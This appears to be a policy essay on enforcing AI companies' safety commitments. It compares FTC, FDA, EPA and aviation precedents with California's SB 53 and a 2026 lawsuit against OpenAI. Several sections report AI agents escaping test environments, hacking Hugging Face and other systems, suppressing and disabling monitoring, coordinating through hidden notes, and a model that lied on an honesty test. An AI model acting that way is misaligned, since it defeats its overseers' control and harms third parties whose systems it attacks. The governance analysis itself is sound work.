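### Four ways a promise becomes binding

Deception law is the oldest way to enforce a company's safety promises. A company doesn't have to promise anything about safety, but what it does say must not mislead people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and mattered to the consumer's choices, but it does not have to prove intent. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable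 Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored.

Deception law works best against a company that keeps advertising a safeguard it has stopped using. A company that breaks a safety promise may have misled nobody if it meant the promise when it made it and publicly announced the change.

When an authority accuses a company of deception, the company often settles by accepting an order on its future conduct. After that, the authority only has to prove that the company broke the order. A statute can have a similar effect without any earlier offence. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A company may also give written commitments in return for consent it needs from an authority.

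| | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | Usual penalty | Who can weaken the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | FTC, state attorneys general, some private plaintiffs | A misleading statement | An order, plus fines under state law | The company |
| Settlement order | The authority that obtained it | A breach of the order | Fines, which can be very large | The authority or a court |
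| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A breach of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | The company, if it publishes its reasons |
| Negotiated agreement | The authority that signed it | A breach of a written term | A court order to comply | Both sides together |

Fines under state deception laws may look small, but they can add up because courts can count every misleading communication separately. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Florida's suit against OpenAI seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

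Private groups can also sue under California's law, but they cannot collect these penalties and must show that they lost money or property. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask for a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

### Facebook's settlement order

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled, and the FTC's order became final in August 2012. The company paid nothing, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. But for 20 years the order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to run a privacy programme that an outside assessor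 would examine every two years.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, with the FTC's approval. PwC found in its 2013, 2015 and 2017 reports that the privacy programme was working effectively.

Over the same period, a political consultancy called Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Only about 270,000 people had installed the personality quiz that collected the data, but Facebook also let apps take data about users' friends. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC still gave the programme a clean result in its third report, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had known about one of its worst failures for much of that time. The public learned the scale of the transfer in March 2018.

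An assessment like PwC's mostly tests whether the controls a company has described are in place. A company can pass even if those controls do little to stop an app developer from selling the data it collects. The FTC evidently recognised the problem, because it later barred Facebook's assessor from relying mainly on what management said.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook had told users they could restrict their posts to friends while it let the friends' apps collect them, and that it had policed developers less strictly if they brought in money. The fine was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the company's shares rose on the day the figure leaked. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought the fine was too small compared with what Facebook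 had gained.

Without the 2012 order, the FTC would probably have had to settle for another set of promises. But journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee exposed the breach, and the order did not help the FTC find it. The stricter assessments seem to have worked better. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of breaking the new order as well, and this time it could cite gaps that the assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation.

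### Makena and the promise to finish a trial

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs for serious conditions before proving that the drugs help patients. Under *accelerated approval*, the company shows that the drug affects something reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size. In return it must complete a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails or never finishes, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

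In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. In a trial of 463 women, 37 percent of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those who did not. The FDA thought that fewer early births were likely to mean healthier babies, but the confirmatory trial would have to show this.

That trial had begun in 2009 and took nine years. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, few patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, and about three-quarters of the 1,708 participants came from other countries. Of the women who received Makena, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those who received a placebo, and their babies were no healthier.

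| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | FDA approves Makena |
| March 2019 | The manufacturer announces that the confirming trial has failed |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| October 2022 | After a hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
| April 2023 | FDA withdraws approval |

The manufacturer argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the first, so it might have missed a benefit for the women who needed the drug most. The objection was reasonable, because the American participants in the first trial did have much higher rates of premature birth. But the company kept selling the drug for four years after the only trial designed to confirm its benefit had found none. The company had kept its promise to run the trial, and most of the delay after 2019 came from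 the procedure for acting on the result.

Other companies were late with the trials themselves. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications since 1992, and that 104 still had unfinished trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, which is about an eighth of all the approvals. Some of these trials had good reasons for running late. Between 2018 and 2021, the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

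Congress gave the FDA more powers that December. The agency can now require a company to have its confirming trial under way while it still needs the agency's approval. The FDA can also set targets for enrolment and completion, and companies must report their progress every six months. Failing to pursue a trial diligently is now an offence in itself, and the FDA can withdraw a drug without the kind of formal hearing that delayed the Makena decision.

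Even under the old system, the FDA could withdraw an approval, but an American state has no such option when an AI developer fails to keep a promise, so it has to find another penalty.

### The Seoul commitments and SB 53

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers made governments several promises that no authority could enforce. They said they would publish safety frameworks, define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

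Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on work by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It reports that Elon Musk's company xAI published its full safety framework six months after the deadline. The framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

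California's SB 53 made safety promises enforceable for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, according to AGORA's copy of the law.

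The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very little to these companies. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, which is more than $1 million every half hour. The penalty section gives no method for counting violations, so the total fine would depend heavily on how a court counts them. If a developer left four required risk assessments out of each of its reports on three models, the maximum could be $1 million for a single violation, $3 million if each report counted separately, or $12 million if each missing assessment did. Even $12 million would deter only a company that had very little to gain from the breach.

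California also does not routinely check companies' compliance, whereas Facebook had an assessor to do so. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### Two allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's main safety policy required. This was the first prominent allegation under SB 53. The policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards against a model deceiving or sabotaging its developer if the model reaches a "High" level of hacking ability, which GPT-5.3-Codex had reached. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the policy, but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read the policy as requiring the safeguards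 only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California law. It covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons (including chemical and biological), manipulation, and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for most of these risks.

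By September 2026, the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any major model since May, including its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

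OpenAI has some room to argue about the tiers, because it promised to use them only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The missing assessment would be harder to explain. OpenAI states plainly in its framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss of control, and SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of such assessments with each new model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary, unless it made no assessment, in which case it may have departed from its framework. An attorney general could find out whether it made one by asking for the records, but the Midas Project cannot compel OpenAI to hand them over.

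### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities in the state. He could therefore object when the company wanted to restructure to raise money more easily. In October 2025 he agreed not to object, and OpenAI accepted a list of conditions in a signed memorandum.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the for-profit's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not investors' returns.

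OpenAI also had to add, within a year, a director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board. That is a fair criticism of the agreement, but OpenAI met its terms.

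A rule about the number of directors is easy to check. It would be far harder to prove that a director was thinking about investors when voting on a safety question, because Attorney General Bonta would need emails or minutes in which someone had carelessly said so. He can insist that the safety committee keep its power to stop a release, but the agreement doesn't require the committee ever to use it.

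He also had the most bargaining power before the restructuring. If OpenAI broke the agreement today, he would have to ask a court to enforce it, and a judge would probably be reluctant to reverse a transaction that investors had since relied on. The FDA had the same problem with drugs already on sale, which is why its new power to demand a trial before approval is so useful.

### The dispute over the "Critical" level

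The July break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of whether OpenAI had to stop developing the models responsible. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of any model that reached the "Critical" level, which is above High, until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model reaches that level in hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, important systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

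Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several AI safety experts said the models seemed to meet this definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition supported them. But he conceded that the first test was vague, since it might also require evidence that the models could exploit the most serious kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

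The second test seems closer to what happened. The agents had the general goal of solving the test and came up with the idea of attacking another company themselves. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a well-protected target, or that using stolen login details and familiar techniques isn't a new strategy. Experts could disagree in good faith, and the framework gives nobody outside OpenAI a say in the answer.

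OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached the Critical level. In its initial statement on the incident, OpenAI promised to take the results of its review to two of its own bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had rated "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. The announcement did not separately mention the unreleased research model that had done most of the hacking.

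The company then paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on all models it planned to release, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold*. These measures were a real burden, and OpenAI later complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. It is debatable whether they amounted to the promised halt, which was to last only until OpenAI had *specified* the necessary safeguards. Read literally, the promise let the company end the halt by writing the safeguards down. OpenAI released Astra, by then rated Critical, in early September.

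An outside authority would have struggled to overrule any of these decisions:

- *California's attorney general* can enforce the document that OpenAI designated under SB 53. Its top hacking tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but it contains no explicit promise to halt development. OpenAI says there that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond what the law requires, which would help its lawyers argue that the promise to halt is voluntary.
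- *The EU AI Office* could test the models and form its own view of the danger, but OpenAI's pledge would serve only as evidence of whether it had broken the AI Act.
- *The US government* had persuaded OpenAI to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. It did so even though the president's order on testing expressly created no licensing requirement.

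A group of state attorneys general also called on OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They could make this request without deciding what Critical meant, but they could not force OpenAI to comply without a court order.

### Whether enforceable promises become weaker promises

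A company that can be sued over its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. If lawyers rewrite every safety framework until it contains no promise the company could break, the public may be worse off than when the promises were ambitious and voluntary.

Anthropic's conduct around SB 53 is the best evidence for this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had been the strictest framework in the industry, with a commitment to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. Gallagher says this document defines levels of risk without requiring any particular safeguard at each level. In May, OpenAI similarly left its promise to halt out of the framework it designated for California.

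California's SB 53 does less to explain why companies weakened their pause commitments. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026 from its voluntary policy, which the law did not cover. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI had loosened its policy in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed the law. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Competition seems to have weakened these promises, while the prospect of enforcement led companies to keep their strictest promises out of the documents a state could enforce.

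Strict promises can also distort a company's judgement before any regulator gets involved. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. When crossing a threshold could cost a company billions, in court or in the market, the employees who test for it are in a difficult position, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company do the testing.

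When a company weakens a voluntary promise, how much the public loses depends on whether the company would have kept the original. xAI broke its honesty threshold within a week, so the public would have lost little if the threshold had been weaker. OpenAI's Critical level was more valuable, even without court enforcement, because outsiders could quote it in July and ask why the company had not stopped.

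Legislators could limit the problem by setting minimum requirements for what frameworks must contain. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an independent board under government supervision writes the standards that companies must follow. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is better because it leaves the contents open, as the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to specify good practice. California can still choose an approach between the two. Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state has yet to make in implementing the law.

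The timing of changes to a safety framework may be easier to regulate than their content. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, less than two weeks after it announced that Astra might be Critical. The rewrite may well improve a policy that dates largely from 2023, but a company should not be able to relax a limit because one of its models has just reached it. A law could apply weaker terms only to models whose training begins after the change, and hold the developer to its earlier promises for current models.

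## What companies disclose once the state investigates

Before an authority can enforce a safety promise, it has to find out what happened inside the company. A developer that isn't under investigation has some good reasons to share this information, because a frank account of an accident reassures customers, warns other developers and may persuade legislators that the company can police itself. Once an investigation opens, the same account can become evidence, and the company's lawyers will want to review every sentence before release. The company may therefore become less open when the state most needs the facts, or stop disclosing them altogether.

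Evidence law adds to the problem. If a company in California fixes a hazard after an accident, its opponents can't use the fix to prove fault, because the legislature did not want anyone to leave a hazard in place for fear of a lawsuit. The state's courts have not extended that protection to a company's own investigation of the accident. OpenAI could therefore tighten its test environment without harming its position in court, but it took a legal risk by publishing a long explanation of how the old one had failed.

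Uber hid a data breach from the FTC while the agency was investigating an earlier one. In November 2016 Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified in that investigation. Ten days later he learned that hackers had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It told neither the FTC nor the public for a year. Uber later paid the American states $148 million, and a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC. The breach became public only because new managers took over and chose to disclose it, and the number of companies that have kept similar secrets is unknown.

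### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 as part of his investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco.

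The state has not yet proved any of its allegations. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The complaint also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

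According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta at his press conference calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

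The gap between 27 and 80 looks bad, but how bad depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI may have concealed serious incidents, or it may have left out dozens of trivial ones in which an agent briefly exceeded its permissions. The state says it can't tell which, because OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Bonta's office alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

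California is also using OpenAI's voluntary publications in its lawsuit against the company. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers could learn from both publications, but their use in the lawsuit could lead lawyers to advise those developers against publishing anything similar.

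OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Smalley, the company said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, which seems to conflict with the state's account of the subpoenas. In the parts of its reply that the press quoted, OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80.

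OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed breakouts, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If the practice is common, a judge may find it harder to call it reckless. But that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what the company said about its own safeguards.

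OpenAI may also have had legitimate reasons to withhold material. Only 47 days passed between the subpoena of 30 September and the lawsuit, and companies routinely negotiate with investigators over how much to search and in what order. Some records could reveal unfixed security flaws or confidential details about the organisations attacked. Without the subpoenas and the correspondence about them, an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI was obstructing the investigation or responding as any large company would.

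Bonta's office had earlier spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). If OpenAI had been slow to hand over documents then, it would have delayed its own restructuring, whereas delay in the 2026 investigation mostly hurt the state.

### What the state wants from the court

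The lawsuit makes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. States have used public nuisance law against polluters and opioid companies. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a connected computer, so the public ends up paying to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

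He is seeking civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, remove the danger and return money it improperly obtained. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), though counting misleading statements instead could make the total much higher. The orders would probably still matter more to OpenAI, because they could put its testing under a judge's supervision.

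The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's response was not yet due in early December.

### Why Bonta turned to general consumer law

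The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base claims on violations of other statutes. A comparison of the three laws suggests why Bonta led with the first two.

SB 53 fits the facts poorly. The state's emergency office had said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, so Bonta had little basis for a case that OpenAI failed to report it. He could have alleged that OpenAI violated its safety framework, but SB 53 makes only the designated framework enforceable, while the complaint refers more broadly to internal policies and public assurances. SB 53 also does not specify how secure a test environment must be.

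SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas the older laws let a judge order a company to change its practices. California would probably also use consumer law to enforce AB 2013, its statute requiring AI developers to describe their training data. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own.

In September, Bonta had new grounds to sue developers under SB 53, but the law had given him no new investigative powers, such as a right to inspect a model or demand a complete list of incidents. He had to rely on the general subpoena power that California gives its department heads, and the state must ask a court to enforce such a subpoena if a company resists. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can fine a developer for an incomplete answer.

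Suing gave him a better way to get evidence, because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge settles any objections. If OpenAI did withhold records, it may therefore have gained only time. But delay helps a company that releases a major model every few months, and the court could take years to decide what OpenAI should have changed in 2026.

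### What made polluters report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to solve the same problem since 1995 with its Audit Policy, which lets a company avoid most of the penalty for a violation it finds and reports itself. If the company meets nine conditions, the EPA waives all of the "gravity-based" penalty, the part that reflects how serious the violation was. It waives 75 percent if the company meets every condition except the one requiring a systematic search for violations. The EPA can still take away any money the company saved by breaking the law.

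Under the 2000 version, the company must also report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally fix it within 60 days, and cooperate afterwards. It must come forward before the government or a private plaintiff would probably have found the violation. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious actual harm don't qualify. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

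In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), which preceded their work on the Clean Air Act, Short and Toffel examined which facilities used the policy. They assembled a comprehensive dataset of disclosures and combined it with records of regulators' activity at the facilities to test whether recent enforcement made a facility more likely to report itself. They found that several kinds of enforcement did, as did immunity from prosecution for the violations a facility disclosed.

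The study was observational, so the link between inspections and disclosure may partly reflect that regulators tend to visit facilities with more violations, which have more to report. Inspections may also remind managers of rules they had forgotten. The results do not support the idea that regulators get more disclosure by inspecting less.

It is less clear how much the EPA learned. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those the agency found itself. The self-reported violations were mostly minor, and many concerned paperwork. A company may report a missing form to earn goodwill but not report a leaking tank. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), however, Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that those facilities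 went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Even if the disclosures were minor, they seem to have identified companies that were making an effort.

### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

Aviation separates the body that collects reports from the body that punishes. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

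The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the scheme excludes.

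The FAA also offers limited immunity. If it learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved an accident, a crime or a lack of qualification, and the pilot must have had no proven violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record. The immunity therefore gives honest pilots a strong reason to report quickly without protecting reckless ones.

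Pilots, controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports, which shows that they trust the scheme. The number of reports can't show how many crashes the scheme prevented. Because people choose what to report, the totals also don't show how common each mistake is.

Two features of the aviation reporting scheme would be hard to copy in AI. Removing names from reports protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are so few frontier developers that any competitor could guess whose agents had built a message board in a package service. The scheme also protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas an AI engineer who sees an escape mostly risks losing a job. The FAA's separate programme for airlines that report their own violations is probably a better model for AI developers, and its conditions look much like the EPA's.

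### Whether to punish a company that discloses

Companies will learn not to disclose violations if the state penalises every company that does. But if it penalises none of them, companies can break the rules, report themselves and pay nothing. Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a state can avoid both outcomes by charging companies that report themselves a smaller fine than those it catches.

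Suppose the fine for an undisclosed violation is *F* and the chance that the state discovers it is *p*. A company that stays silent expects to pay *pF*. If the fine for companies that report, *R*, is just below *pF*, reporting is slightly cheaper than silence. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so companies are still deterred. With a fine of 1,000 and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected fine is 200, so a reduced fine of 190 would be low enough to encourage reporting. A fine of zero would also encourage reporting, but it would remove the deterrent.

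Their basic model leaves out something that matters a good deal to AI developers. A disclosure also invites private lawsuits, cases from other states and bad publicity. Call the cost of all that *L*, and suppose it follows whenever the violation becomes known. Reporting now costs *R* + *L*, while silence costs *p*(*F* + *L*) on average, so the company reports only if

*R* < *pF* − (1 − *p*)*L*

For a fine of 1,000, the highest reduced fine that still makes reporting worthwhile is:

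| Chance of discovery | No other costs | Other costs of 100 | Other costs of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | No fine is low enough |
| 0.2 | 200 | 120 | No fine is low enough |
| 0.4 | 400 | 340 | 220 |

If a company would lose a lot by disclosing, apart from any state penalty, and is unlikely to be found out, it will not disclose even if the state offers complete immunity. The state can still get it to disclose by making discovery more likely, which fits Short and Toffel's finding on enforcement. The state could also restrict how others may use the company's report. OpenAI is close to the case where these other losses are high, since at least eight other states were already suing it over ChatGPT and California can't waive their claims.

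There is little evidence from AI so far, because Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in July, before anyone had sued over the break-in. It will take a year or two to see how the November lawsuit affects what other developers disclose.

California could use the EPA's conditions to sort OpenAI's incidents. The company would deserve substantial credit for those it found itself and reported promptly. It would deserve little for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim found the intrusion first, and even less for incidents that outsiders exposed or that it admitted only after the investigation began. A judge could already draw similar distinctions, since courts setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law consider factors such as the seriousness, persistence and wilfulness of the misconduct. But a developer deciding whether to report an incident can't rely on a discount that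 a judge might grant years later. A published policy with fixed percentages would let it calculate the discount in advance.

A state can also offer confidentiality. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't promise that the attorney general won't use them in a lawsuit. California could make that promise for near misses, as the FAA does for pilots, but exclude deliberate violations and incidents that harmed others. The promise would protect only the report, not the underlying facts, so a company couldn't make evidence unusable by reporting it.

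### Employees as another source

Employees can tell the state what their company has chosen not to disclose. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter, which would make it hard for directors to claim they didn't know about a reported danger.

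California's AI law, as passed, protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors and probably most engineers. An on-call worker who answered a security alert in June 2026 would have needed legal advice to know whether the law covered them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments restricted eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

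An employee making a report must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is high, so an employee who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May would have struggled to claim either.

California's general whistleblower law fills some of the gap. It protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken a law, so an OpenAI engineer could probably have told Bonta that the company's public claims about its test environments were false. It does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and much of what is dangerous in AI development is legal. The simplest fix would be to extend SB 53's protection to everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and to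 reports of any serious loss of control over a model.

Better protection would also change what companies report on their own. An employee doesn't pay the company's fines or defend its lawsuits, so the costs that keep a developer silent deter its employees much less. If managers think an employee may call the attorney general, they will expect a higher chance of discovery. In the example above, raising that chance from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough to make a company with heavy outside costs report itself, even if no employee ever called.

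## Which authority has jurisdiction

An employee who wants to report a danger has to choose which authority to contact, and may choose one that has no power over the matter. The same can happen with a company's report or a victim's complaint. Sometimes no authority has jurisdiction, which is a *gap*. Other times there is a *leaderless overlap*, in which several authorities each have jurisdiction over part of the matter, but none is in charge and each can reasonably expect another to act.

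Gaps and overlaps in jurisdiction both look like official inaction from outside, but they need different remedies. Closing a gap takes a new legal power, while resolving an overlap takes a decision about who leads, and adding another agency may make the overlap worse. American regulators faced both problems, or thought they did, with the Texan financier Robert Allen Stanford.

### Twelve years of warnings about Stanford

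Stanford owned a bank in Antigua and a brokerage in Houston, Stanford Group Company, which sold the bank's certificates of deposit. A customer who buys a certificate of deposit lends a bank money for a fixed period at a fixed rate. Stanford's certificates paid far more than those of American banks, supposedly from safe investments, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in February 2009, investors had about $7.2 billion in the certificates. A jury convicted Stanford in 2012.

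The SEC's Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford since 1997. Its examiners, who inspected firms, spent six days at the brokerage that August. They worked out that the bank was paying 11 to 13.75 percent a year in interest and referral fees, more than any safe investment could earn. They also noticed that Stanford had put $19 million of cash into the brokerage, and that he and one of his companies owed the bank almost exactly that amount. They recorded a "possible Ponzi scheme" and passed the case to the office's enforcement staff, who investigated and sued firms.

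The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns* (2010) describes what followed. The examiners went back in 1998, 2002 and 2004 and reached much the same conclusion each time. Meanwhile, the certificates held by the brokerage's customers grew from roughly $250 million to $640 million and then $1.5 billion. All or part of the case also moved between authorities, including NASD, the brokers' self-regulator, a private body under SEC oversight that became FINRA in 2007.

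| Date | From | To | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | SEC examiners | SEC enforcement | Enforcement opened an inquiry eight months later and closed it within three |
| August 1998 | SEC enforcement | NASD | The head of enforcement recalled a referral, but investigators found no trace of one |
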